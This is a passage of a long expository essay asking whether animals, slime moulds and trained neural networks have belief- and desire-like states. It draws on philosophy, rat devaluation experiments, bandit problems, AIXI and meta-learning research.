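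Davidson also had a shorter argument about a dog that chases a cat up a maple. We might say the dog thinks the cat went up the tree, but nothing settles whether it thinks the cat went up the *maple*, so perhaps it has no definite thought at all. Roskies replies that this assumes that only language can make a thought definite, which Davidson doesn't show. Even if thoughts must be like sentences, the dog could have an inner language that it can't speak, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed.

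### How much the concept of belief involves

Roskies's main objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes all the premises true.

Having the concept of belief could mean fully understanding that people can have false beliefs. Psychologists usually test for this by asking a child where someone will look for a toy that was moved while that person was out of the room. On the standard view, children pass at about four. But two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they believe it. If the standard view is correct, a child can have beliefs without this concept. Some researchers think, based on tests that don't involve speech, that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they are correct, the concept doesn't require language. Davidson's argument needs belief to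 require the concept and the concept to require language, so on this reading it fails whichever view is correct.

A weaker meaning is the recognition that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. This fits Davidson's remarks about surprise, but creatures without language seem to recognise this too. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations.

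A defender of Davidson could answer, with some force, that looking longer isn't surprise in his sense. Roskies describes the infant as registering a mismatch between what it expects and what it sees, and giving priority to what it sees. A Q-learner does something similar whenever it corrects a stored estimate. If that is enough for a concept of belief, then the Q-learner's table of numbers has one too. Presumably the infant has something more, and a plausible candidate is that it expects two toys, whereas the table contains only expected amounts of reward. But this difference is in what the expectation is about, and the infant needs no language for it.

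In an intermediate sense, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute mental states to others. In one experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees went for food only when a dominant male couldn't see it. Roskies grants that it is less clear whether any animal attributes *beliefs* to others, and that doing so may require language. But Davidson gives no good reason to think a creature must attribute beliefs to others before it can have its own.

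Roskies suggests that the argument seems persuasive because readers take the concept in a weak sense when they consider whether believers need it, and in a strong sense when they consider whether it needs language. Triangulation doesn't support the argument, since two animals could respond to an object and to each other without words. These objections remove a reason to deny that rats have beliefs, but they aren't evidence that rats do.

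### Reasons that work in only one setting

Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can act for reasons of its own without having concepts that it can apply to any subject. It must be able to pursue the same goal by different means, use the same means for different goals, and make mistakes.

Hurley imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, works out that A dominates C, and uses this to get what it wants. The same monkey might be unable to make the same kind of inference about how much fruit three trees have. It might have evolved to reason this way only about rank. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

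The condition about mistakes is harder to meet than it looks. A thermostat adjusts what it does to reach a target, but nothing in its workings determines whether it is pursuing one target badly or another target well. Hurley suggests that a more complex system can make real mistakes if it also has a history, such as evolution by natural selection, that gives it a function. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this. However, philosophers have the same trouble explaining what determines whether a human speaker is following one rule badly or a different rule well, so language doesn't obviously solve the problem.

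Training might give a machine a function in much the same way. A Q-learner would still fail to meet Hurley's other condition, because its table contains no goals to combine with new means. R-Max comes much closer to meeting it.

José Luis Bermúdez also allows thought without language, in *Thinking without Words* (2003), but he sets narrower limits. According to Carruthers, who reviewed the book, Bermúdez credits some animals with a "proto-rationality". Unlike us, these animals don't calculate expected utility or reflect on what would satisfy their desires and how likely each action is to achieve this. He also holds that an animal makes a genuine decision only if it selects an action on "consequence-sensitive grounds". Rats qualify, because their behaviour depends on what their actions cause, but many other animals don't.

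Carruthers thinks the first contrast assumes too much of people, who mostly use simple rules of thumb instead of calculating expected utility. He thinks the second rests on a mistake about what practical reasoning involves. If you want water and believe the stream has some, you have to think about water and the stream to reason that you should go there, but you don't have to think about your own wants and beliefs.

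Carruthers's main objection concerns navigation. The Tunisian desert ant wanders up to a hundred metres from its nest, zigzagging over ground it has never crossed. When it finds food, it heads home in a straight line, and it can later go straight back to the food. It does this by keeping track of the distance and direction of each leg of the journey. Carruthers argues that such an animal can use its information about places for different goals, which is a simple form of belief and desire. It need not represent its own movements as causes of anything. He says that when he is thirsty and walks to the fridge for a beer, he doesn't think of walking as a cause of his satisfaction either.

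An ant's information and motivation can change separately, and this example shows that Bermúdez's test for decisions is too strict. But expected utility also requires something to connect each option with its results. In the ant, a fixed routine for walking in a given direction may supply that connection. This works as long as walking gets the ant where it is going, but an ant that relied entirely on the routine couldn't compare walking with another way of getting there.

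None of this explains how an animal without sentences could draw a *rational* inference. The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes that such an inference is a judgement of similarity. The animal groups its situation with others in which an action was appropriate, and the judgement is rational if it responds to the features that make up the animal's reasons for acting. Whether the judgement is also justified depends on how well those features fit the animal's environment. A plain Q-table can't make such judgements, because it treats every state as unrelated to the others. A neural network often responds in similar ways to similar states, so on Buckner's view it would matter which similarities the network had learned.

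### Testing for belief and desire

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. Or it might press because it expects food to follow and wants the food. Drummond and Niv trace the first explanation to the early psychologist Edward Thorndike and the second to his fellow psychologist Edward Tolman, and point out that the two explanations make different predictions. If Tolman was right, the rat should press less when pressing no longer brings food or when the rat no longer wants the food.

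Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine made these the criteria for goal-directed action. An action must depend on whether it causes the outcome, which corresponds to belief, and on what the outcome is currently worth to the animal, which corresponds to desire. Hurley compares two things rats do for food, using results that Dickinson discussed with Cecilia Heyes in 1993:

| Change | Approaching the place where food arrives | Pressing a lever for food |
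|---|---|---|
| The action no longer brings food | Rats carry on | Rats do it less |
| Illness makes the food unappealing | Rats do it less at once | Rats do it less once they have tasted the food again |

Rats keep approaching even when approaching makes the experimenter withhold food. So they don't approach in order to get food, although whether they approach does depend on whether they like the food.

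The test of cause and effect is not decisive by itself, because a Q-learner would also stop pressing a lever that no longer worked, once enough unrewarded presses had lowered the value it had stored for pressing. The test of worth is more informative, because experimenters can change what the food is worth to the animal without letting it press the lever.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, so that those rats came to dislike them. Finally they gave all the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets, so the rats couldn't learn directly that pressing led to something unpleasant. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

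A Q-learner would have failed this test, because its stored value for an action doesn't reflect a reward's loss of worth until it tries the action again. Both groups of rats would have pressed less as their presses went unrewarded, but Q-learners in their place would have shown the same decline in both groups. To press less because of an illness unrelated to the lever, a rat has to combine what pressing produces with what that product is now worth.

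The lower right-hand entry in the table is odd, because the rats seem to know already that they dislike the food. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed a similar effect with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then fed them more to reduce their hunger. When tested without pellets, the rats pressed noticeably less only if they had previously eaten the pellets while less hungry. Psychologists call this incentive learning. The usual explanation is that a rat stores a value for each food and changes it by eating the food. R-Max's reward table works roughly this way, because R-Max learns about rewards only by receiving them.

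### Actions that become habits

Adams found in 1982 that the result depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets lost their appeal, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists took this to mean that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit, which the rat performs regardless of what the food is worth.

Later experiments suggest this is too simple. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training, and retested the last group after another 15 days. In the middle of training the rats responded when the reward lost value, but not at the beginning or the end. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions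 for either 20 or 60 days and found that the two groups were equally goal-directed on an overall measure.

Habits can also form quickly. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes 13 rats for which the appearance of the lever signalled the start of each trial. After one session of training, the rats changed their behaviour when the reward lost value, but after six sessions they no longer did. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals, and kept following the signals after the food had lost its appeal. A clear signal to act may therefore contribute more to habit formation than repetition does.

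The evidence in people is weaker still. In a 2009 experiment, people with moderate training responded less for a food they no longer wanted, while people with extensive training didn't. Other researchers then failed in all five of their attempts to produce habits through extra training, two of which repeated that experiment. Four laboratories later ran a joint experiment and found no overall effect of training, although people with less stress and anxiety seemed to form habits as they practised.

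These results cast doubt on the idea that repetition alone creates habits, but not on Adams and Dickinson's basic finding that rats can press less for food they no longer want. They also show that one failed test is weak evidence that an animal is incapable of goal-directed action. The rats that Iguchi and colleagues tested after two days of training ignored the loss of value, but a separate group responded to it after eight days of the same training. The first group may have failed because they had received too little training.

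### Tree search and stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that habits and goal-directed actions come from two kinds of reinforcement learning in the same brain. The model-free system that produces habits stores action values, while the model-based system that produces goal-directed actions searches a tree of possible futures.

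The tree-search system calculates the value of an action from the states it could lead to:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, b)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action available there. The calculation continues until it reaches an outcome, whose value is its worth to the animal. Suppose a press delivers a pellet to the food tray 90% of the time, and a pellet is worth 1. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If illness reduces the worth of a pellet to 0.1, the next calculation gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whereas a stored value would stay at 0.9.

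Daw and colleagues suggest that when the two systems disagree, the brain acts on the more certain estimate, the one with lower variance. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because each new observation immediately affects the value of every action that could lead to what was observed. Stored values take longer to learn, since information has to travel back through them one step at a time. But every step of a search introduces some error, whereas looking up a stored value introduces almost none.

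This explains several results. Tree search should control lever pressing early in training, and stored values should take over later. Going to the tray is closer to the food and so needs a shorter search, which would explain why rats keep adjusting this action to the food's worth even after long training. Rats that learn two actions, each producing a different food, have less experience of each action, so tree search should stay in control for longer. Daw and colleagues simulated these tasks and found the same pattern.

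Brain injuries provide further evidence. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still adjust their behaviour when a reward loses value, even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, fail to adjust even after only moderate training. Each system seems able to take over when the other is impaired, which would be hard to explain if rats had only one way of choosing.

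However, Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern rather than the exact rates of pressing, so other models might do equally well. Iguchi's result is also hard for their model to explain, because tree search should control behaviour at the very beginning, when the rats ignored the loss of value.

Their model also suggests a different explanation of incentive learning. Tasting the food again might make the tree-search system's existing estimates more certain, so that this system takes control of lever pressing. If so, rats whose stored-value system is disabled shouldn't need to taste the food again, whereas the usual explanation predicts that they would.

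### Whether the rat's expectation is a proposition

A rat that passes both of Dickinson and Balleine's tests has states that work like a belief about the lever and a desire for the food. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) argue in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* that the tests don't settle whether either state is a propositional attitude, because a representation can guide this kind of choice without having parts that the animal can recombine.

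They give the example of a restaurant where customers order by number. When the waiter writes "142", the chef cooks Sichuan beef with rice, and "147" means beef in oyster sauce with noodles. Each number is a complete instruction, but no part of it stands for beef. If the waiter wrote in English, the chef could see from the orders how many portions of beef to prepare. With numbers, he has to look up each dish. Human thoughts are more like the English orders, because someone who thinks that a dog is brown can reuse the idea of a dog to think that dogs are warm-blooded.

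Shea and colleagues suspect that rats represent things by something like numerical labels, which have no meaningful parts. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water ought to pull the chain when it is later thirsty. In Dickinson and Balleine's experiments, rats did so only if they had already drunk sugar water when thirsty. A person could infer from sugar water being a liquid that it quenches thirst, but a rat that represents sugar water by such a label would have to learn this separately.

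The evidence is not conclusive. In another experiment, rats chose correctly without this experience, perhaps because the solution was weaker and tasted more like water, or because they had drunk something similar before. Daw and colleagues' explanation of incentive learning is a rival, since the rats could have failed because of which system was in control rather than how either system represents sugar water. Shea and colleagues accept that there is no simple test for concepts, because a detailed enough set of labels could produce any particular behaviour.

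Whether belief needs language also depends on what propositions are. Roskies notes that some philosophers identify them with sentences, and others with sets of possible worlds or states of affairs. A rat's expectation that a pellet will come could be an attitude to a state of affairs even if the expectation has no parts corresponding to words.

Decision theory doesn't seem to require concepts. To calculate an expected utility, an agent has to tell the possible outcomes apart and keep the probability of each one separate from its value. Labels such as "142" are enough for that. So if the mentalistic reading requires only inner states that play the roles of belief and desire, as Dietrich and List hold, it can apply to a rat that presses less often after an illness. If it requires thoughts built from concepts, the experiments don't settle whether it applies to the rat.

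Even on the more generous version, the theory applies to only some of a rat's actions. After long training, the same rat may go to the tray because it wants a pellet but press the lever out of habit. Daw and colleagues stress that the habitual and goal-directed systems serve the same ends, and a stored value can be the more accurate guide when the animal has plenty of experience and the food keeps its worth. On the thin reading, then, pressing out of habit can be rational, even though no belief about the lever would explain it.

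### Inconsistent choices in a single cell

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no neurons that spreads over the forest floor in search of food. According to *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025), it moves by rhythmic contractions that push its contents from one part of the cell to another, without central control. Biologists can still offer it options and test whether it chooses consistently, which is all that matters on the behaviouristic reading.

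In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested how slime moulds choose between options, using the fact that they like oats and avoid light. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that the moulds showed no preference between a 3% concentration of oats in the dark and a 5% concentration in the light. Latty and Beekman then added a third option that was worse than either. According to *Slime molds and the independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2018), a blog post that draws on a book by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, the moulds then chose the 3% oats in the dark more than three times as often as the 5% oats in the light. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes this effect in moulds that had gone without food.

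People do the same when an overpriced bottle on a wine list makes the next most expensive one look reasonable. If each option had a fixed utility, adding a poor one shouldn't change how the other two compare. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom about mixing gambles. The moulds' preferences between pairs were transitive. But no single utility function over the three foods fits both sets of choices, so the behaviouristic reading fails if the foods are the options.

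A behaviourist could describe the options more finely, so that 3% oats next to a poor alternative is a different option from 3% oats without one. As with the robot that registers a moved lamp, this could make any behaviour consistent. It is more convincing if there is an independent reason why the difference should matter to the animal, and biologists have found some:

- Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that starlings can look inconsistent because different sets of options leave them in different states of hunger.
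- *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The options available now can indicate what food will be available soon, so a poor third option may be relevant after all.

The second explanation separates the behaviouristic reading from the thin one, because an animal can fail an economist's test of consistency as a result of getting as much food as possible. The moulds may not have been doing this. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* suggests instead that the inconsistency comes from positive feedback, in which a response to one option encourages more of the same response. House-hunting *Temnothorax* ants, which also choose without central control, avoid this inconsistency in some situations.

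### A slime mould with two arms to explore

In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) tested how well slime moulds do on a version of the two-lever problem, which statisticians call a two-armed bandit after the slot machine. They put each mould between two strips of jelly, each 31 millimetres long and made up of one-millimetre blocks, some containing oats and others plain. The mould could grow along both strips, and the researchers counted it as choosing the one whose end it reached first.

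In the simplest comparison, one strip had 4 blocks of food and the other had 8. Other versions had 8 against 16, or 11 against 16, with the food either evenly spaced or in random positions. In the hardest, both strips had 8 blocks of food, but the blocks varied in richness and one strip contained twice the total amount of oats. In every version, significantly more than half of the moulds chose the better strip. When the food was evenly spaced, they usually explored about 7 blocks along each strip before choosing, and when it wasn't, about 11 or 12. When the strips were equally good, the moulds went on exploring both.

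Reid and colleagues then compared ten rules that the moulds might be following. The best fit was a rule on which the mould's next move is to the right with probability

A(right) / [A(left) + A(right)]

where each A is the number of food blocks found on that side so far, plus one. A mould that has found three on the right and one on the left would move right with probability 4/6, or about 67%. It needs no central calculation to do this, because each part of the cell that meets food can draw more of the cell towards it. Since Reid and colleagues tested each mould only once, they credit evolution rather than individual learning with producing the rule.

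*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, defines a decision as selecting one of several options because of features the chooser can perceive. It deliberately leaves out mechanism. By this definition, both slime moulds and thermostats make decisions. On the mentalistic reading, the experiment provides no evidence of probabilities or utilities inside the mould, because the best-fitting rule uses only a count of successes. Nobody has shown that a mould would avoid a strip because its food had been devalued elsewhere, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did with the lever.

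The thin reading does apply, because oats help a mould to grow and the experimenters know which strip has more. They can therefore judge how well the rule works, and in simulations it did well compared with the best possible strategy. They can also identify cases where it would go wrong, because it ignores plain blocks. A mould that had found food in five of twenty blocks on the left and four of five on the right would move right with a probability of only 5/11, or about 45%, although food was more than three times as common on the right.

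## A Bayesian bandit player and a network trained to match it

A player that counts losses as well as wins, and works out what they imply, can do better than the slime mould on the same kind of problem. Two very different agents play simple bandits, whose levers statisticians call arms, about equally well. One calculates with probabilities. The other is a neural network trained by reward, and its engineers gave it no probabilities or formula for calculating them. Because the two agents earn nearly the same, the difference between them matters mostly for the mentalistic reading.

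### What one more pull can teach

Suppose one arm wins 68% of the time, and the player knows this. It starts out knowing nothing about the other arm, so it treats every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. It then pulls the uncertain arm four times and gets three wins and one loss. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next pull wins as

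(wins + 1) / (pulls + 2) = 4/6 = 2/3

With one pull left, the player should choose the known arm, because 0.68 is more than 0.667.

With two pulls left, the first can affect the second. If the uncertain arm wins, its estimate rises to 5/7, or about 0.714, and the player should pull it again. If it loses, the estimate falls to 4/7, or about 0.571, and the player should switch to the known arm. The two ways to start are therefore worth:

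Q(uncertain arm) = 2/3 + (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 0.68) ≈ 1.370

Q(known arm) = 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.360

Starting with the uncertain arm lowers the expected reward from the first pull by about 0.013 and raises it for the second by about 0.023. Decision theorists call that 0.023 gain the value of information. It exists only because the first result might change which arm the player pulls next. If the known arm won 75% of the time, even a win would raise the uncertain arm's estimated chance of winning to only 71.4%, so the information would have no value. Information is more valuable when more pulls remain. With two pulls left, the uncertain arm is worth trying if the known arm wins less than about 68.6% of the time, and with three left, if it wins less than 70% of the time.

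An ε-greedy learner explores as often on the last pull as on the first. The Bayesian player has no separate rule for exploring. It tries the uncertain arm when doing so gives a higher expected total reward.

The player's options are plans. Pulling the uncertain arm is worth 1.370 only if the player will stay after a win and switch after a loss. If it stayed either way, the two pulls would be worth 1.333.

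The player's probabilities and utilities can also change separately. Suppose it learns that a win on the uncertain arm is now worth only 0.9. The first pull of that arm is then worth 0.6, and even after a win the next would be worth only 0.643, so the best plan that starts with the uncertain arm totals 1.28. The player should go straight to the known arm. It can work this out without another pull, and it still estimates that the uncertain arm wins two times in three.

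### Planning over belief states

The hidden state in this problem is the uncertain arm's payout rate, and with a uniform prior the numbers of wins and losses are enough to fix the player's belief state. In other problems the hidden state can change, so the agent has to allow for that before it takes in new evidence:

b′(s′) = η O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum updates the old probabilities b(s) for the effect of action a, using the probability T that a leads from state s to state s′. The agent then multiplies the sum by O, the probability of its new observation o if the state is s′. The number η (eta) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

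A problem with hidden states then becomes equivalent to one without them, in which the belief state plays the part of the state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives the immediate reward for taking action a in belief state b as

r(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

This is the expected utility formula from the first section, with the belief state supplying the probabilities and the reward function R supplying the utilities.

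In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) gave neural networks a set of tasks that includes a standard example, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the treasure's door gives 10. The agent can also listen for an unreliable clue, which gives a reward of −1. Suppose the clue is right 80% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of −45. After one clue, the more promising door is safe with probability 0.8, and opening it still has an expected reward of −12. A second clue that agrees with the first raises the probability to about 0.94 and the expected reward to about 3.5. In a harder version, the tiger can move between steps, so the agent's early clues go out of date if it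 waits too long.

The computation needed to plan this way grows quickly with the number of pulls. Two arms with two possible results each give four branches per pull, so 20 pulls give about a trillion sequences. Bandits have a shortcut, the Gittins index, which is a score calculated separately for each arm. Roughly, it is how good a known arm would have to be before the player should stop trying the uncertain one. Most other problems with hidden states have no such shortcut, and Kuo and colleagues note that exact planning is intractable for all but the simplest problems.

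### AIXI, the same design without limits

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that follows the same steps with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, whereas the bandit player considers only arms with fixed payout rates. AIXI gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program three bits shorter starts with eight times the weight. After each step, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced different observations. To choose an action, it works through every possible sequence of actions and observations up to some horizon, averages the total reward over the remaining programs according to their weights, and takes the first action of the best plan.

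No computer can run AIXI exactly, because there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever produce its next output. But as defined, AIXI is the clearest case of an agent that has probabilities and uses them to maximise expected total reward.

AIXI's utilities are less like ours. It receives reward as part of its input, and its programs predict the reward along with everything else. If a prize becomes worthless, AIXI changes its prediction about its future input. Its one fixed aim is total reward, so anything it learns about what is worth pursuing is information about the world. A person who goes off sugar after an illness seems instead to change what they want.

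AIXI's starting weights also depend on the programming language. In an odd enough language, the shortest programs could describe worlds in which any departure from some routine permanently ends all reward. AIXI would then keep to the routine as long as it brought some reward. AIXI's weights would actually contain this belief, whereas an observer had to invent a belief of this kind to make a motionless stone optimal.

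### A network that learns how to learn

A recurrent neural network processes its inputs one at a time. At each step it computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the new input. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained such networks on four two-armed bandit tasks. In two tasks each pull either won or lost, and in the other two the size of the reward varied. An episode lasted 20 pulls, and the researchers drew new reward rates for every episode. The network's inputs were its last action and the reward that followed.

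This set-up, which researchers call meta-learning, involves learning at two speeds. Over 100 million steps of training, an algorithm adjusted the strengths of the network's connections to increase its discounted reward. After training the connections stay fixed, so anything the network learns about the arms in a new episode has to be in its hidden state, which here consisted of 512 numbers.

We can expect this training to produce Bayesian behaviour for a simple reason. Take all the training episodes in which an arm has produced three wins and one loss. If the researchers draw payout rates uniformly, the next pull of that arm will win in two thirds of those episodes. A network that acts as if the arm were much better or worse than that will earn less reward, and training will tend to correct it. The mixture of training tasks thus serves as the prior. An earlier theoretical paper had argued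 that a fully trained network must be Bayes-optimal, meaning that it earns as much on average as the best possible player who starts with the right prior. Mikulik and colleagues tested this claim.

They compared rewards rather than individual choices, because several policies can be equally good. Across 500 episodes and ten separately trained networks for each task, the networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from Bayes-optimal players. Networks that behaved differently early in training ended up behaving alike. Some that had trained only on episodes of 20 pulls still did well in episodes of 30.

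The training also included a small term for how random the network's actions were, which might have helped it explore. But this term doesn't seem essential. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes an agent that had no explicit incentive to explore and still earned more than ε-greedy learning on a three-armed bandit. The agent stopped exploring when its memory was too short. This makes sense if the network explores to gain information, since an agent can't use information it doesn't retain.

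Bayesian behaviour also depends on what the training rewards. With one pull left, a Bayes-optimal player is indifferent between an arm known to win half the time and an untested arm with a uniform prior, though many people prefer the known odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changes to the training procedure produced agents sensitive to risk and to missing information. So the networks are Bayes-optimal because they were trained to maximise average reward, and a different target would have given them different attitudes to uncertainty.

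### Translating between the two agents

Equal rewards don't show that the network works like the Bayesian player inside, so Mikulik and colleagues asked whether each agent could simulate the other. One agent simulates another if the second agent's states can be consistently translated into the first's so that both then move through matching states and produce matching outputs. For a two-armed bandit whose arms win or lose, the Bayesian player's state needs only four numbers, a count of wins and a count of losses for each arm.

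They first reduced the network's 512 numbers to the four dimensions along which its state varied most. These accounted for 96% and 97% of the variation in the two win-or-lose tasks. They then trained a small network to translate these four dimensions into the Bayesian player's counts, and another to translate in the opposite direction. To test each translation, they compared the translated states with the real ones and checked how much reward the agent would earn by acting on the translated states.

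The Bayesian player could simulate the network very well, but the network could not always simulate the Bayesian player. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network keeps unnecessary information. The Bayesian player is in the same state after win, loss, win as after loss, win, win, whereas the network may be in two different states. The counts of wins and losses then don't determine which state the network is in, so a translation can't recover it from them. Training does not penalise the network for remembering the order.

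Even before training, the bandit networks' states could be translated into counts with little error. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after every different history, so its hidden state is in effect a scrambled record of everything that has happened. A good enough translator can recover the counts from that record, even though the untrained network makes no sensible use of them.

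### Belief-like states in other networks

Hidden states can resemble beliefs even when the network has nothing to decide. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used tasks that other researchers had given to mice. A mouse smells an odour, and a drop of liquid arrives between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, no drop comes in 10% of trials. A Bayesian observer would start with a 90% probability that a drop was on its way. If none had come by the time half of the delivered drops usually arrive, that probability would have fallen to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1), or about 82%.

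The networks had 50 units and learned to output only the expected future reward. Hennig and colleagues then used a linear formula to estimate the correct Bayesian probabilities from each network's activity. In the two versions of the task, the formula accounted for 61% and 67% of the variation in those probabilities, up from 38% and 41% before training. So learning to predict reward had made the networks' states more belief-like, although nobody trained them to represent beliefs.

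Other results make this less impressive. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, even though their activity corresponded much less closely to the Bayesian probabilities over 25 possible states. The task therefore does not require belief-like states. Hennig and colleagues also took suitably chosen random networks, kept their internal connections fixed and trained only the final step that turns activity into a prediction. These networks predicted reward nearly as well, and the researchers could read beliefs out of them too.

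The random networks differed from the fully trained ones in how their activity changed over time. If no drop has come by 2.8 seconds, a Bayesian observer concludes that none is coming and goes back to waiting for the next odour. The fully trained networks returned to their waiting state at roughly the right time, but the best random networks took about 200 steps, or 40 seconds. This timing is better evidence of a belief-like state, because it concerns how the network updates its state and not just what a researcher could infer from it. Training only the final step is also not always enough. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* reports that a network deciding whether to act or wait comes close to Bayes-optimal performance only if training changes its internal connections.

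Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied recurrent networks trained with a form of Q-learning. In one task, the agent sees a clue at the start of a long corridor and has to remember it to turn the right way for a treasure at the far end. They measured how many bits of information the hidden state carried about the correct belief state. In a corridor of length 50, the maximum possible was about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached around 6.5, and none with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

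Across training, the correlation between this information and the agent's return was 0.82 in the shorter corridor and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the four other environments. Both quantities tend to rise during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better beliefs caused the better returns. In the basic corridor, an agent that remembers the clue and its own moves is never uncertain where it is, so the hidden state could equally be a memory or a credence. But the pattern also held when 30% of moves went in a random direction, and on a simulated mountain where the agent had only a noisy reading of its altitude.

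Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the hidden state carried less information about these variables and more about those that mattered. A full Bayesian filter would have tracked them all. Keeping only the information useful for earning reward is efficient, but it could be a handicap if the irrelevant variables began to affect reward.

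### Where the match breaks down

The official NeurIPS summary of the reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) expresses doubt that tasks with a known mathematical solution are much like problems of real significance. Later work partly supports this doubt. A 2026 survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, covers a closely related method that trains recurrent networks on many tasks by reward. On simulated locomotion and robot tasks, these networks improved slightly at first and then hardly at all. Even on a bandit task, about half of the training runs in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) failed to produce a strong policy.

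Kuo and colleagues found a more revealing failure on a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the best arm, so a payment of 0.3 means that arm 3 is best. With only two pulls, starting with the oracle yields 0.55 on average and then a certain 5, for a total of 5.55. Starting with a random one of the first ten arms, and then choosing the best second pull without the oracle, yields only 3.2 on average. The value of information is far larger here than in the example with the 68% arm. A network trained only by reward learned to pull the oracle but didn't use the information consistently.

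In a second design, one part of the network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and another part was trained with rewards to choose actions based on the first part's summary. This network solved the oracle task. On the ordinary two-armed bandit, both designs came close to the best possible return, but the predicting network's summary corresponded more closely to the Bayesian player's state. On the hardest tiger problem, which had a moving tiger and less reliable clues, only the predicting network came close to the optimum.

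A network can also learn to play well without fully Bayesian workings when it isn't trained by reward. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that they had trained on records of past play without using reward as the training signal. One model learned from games played by Thompson sampling, a method that draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from the player's current probabilities and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In theory, ideal training on these games should make a transformer behave like a Thompson sampler.

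Chen and colleagues checked two things that any such sampler has to get right. The order of past results shouldn't matter if the payout rates are fixed, and the player shouldn't expect its opinion to change on average. In the example of the uncertain arm, the current estimate is 2/3. It will become 5/7 with probability 2/3 and 4/7 with probability 1/3, so its expected value is still 2/3. For transformers, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to the probability of choosing each arm.

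All the models failed the order test, and those that could predict both rewards and actions failed the test of future opinion in nearly every setting. Some of the models still played about as well as Thompson sampling. Two models rebuilt so that order couldn't affect them still reacted to other changes that should have made no difference. With 5,000 samples per test, even small departures would show up, so failing a test doesn't show how wrong a model's probabilities were. But since models that failed these tests could still play well, good play is weak evidence of Bayesian calculation.

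### Whether these probabilities are credences

Incoherent probabilities can still be credences, because nobody would have credences if having them required exact Bayesian updating. As Icard points out, perfect probabilistic calculation is physically impossible, and people's judgements of probability often break the axioms because they depend on how someone describes the possibilities.

Icard suggests four marks of a belief-like state:

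- its function is to track some aspect of the world or of the agent itself;
- it can persist when the thing it tracks is out of sight;
- it can combine information from several senses or sources;
- it plays a part in many different decisions and is fairly stable between them.

He contrasts such states with cells in a frog's eye that respond when a small dark object moves nearby and make the frog strike with its tongue. The cells' activity both indicates a fly and causes the strike, and it stops when the fly is gone.

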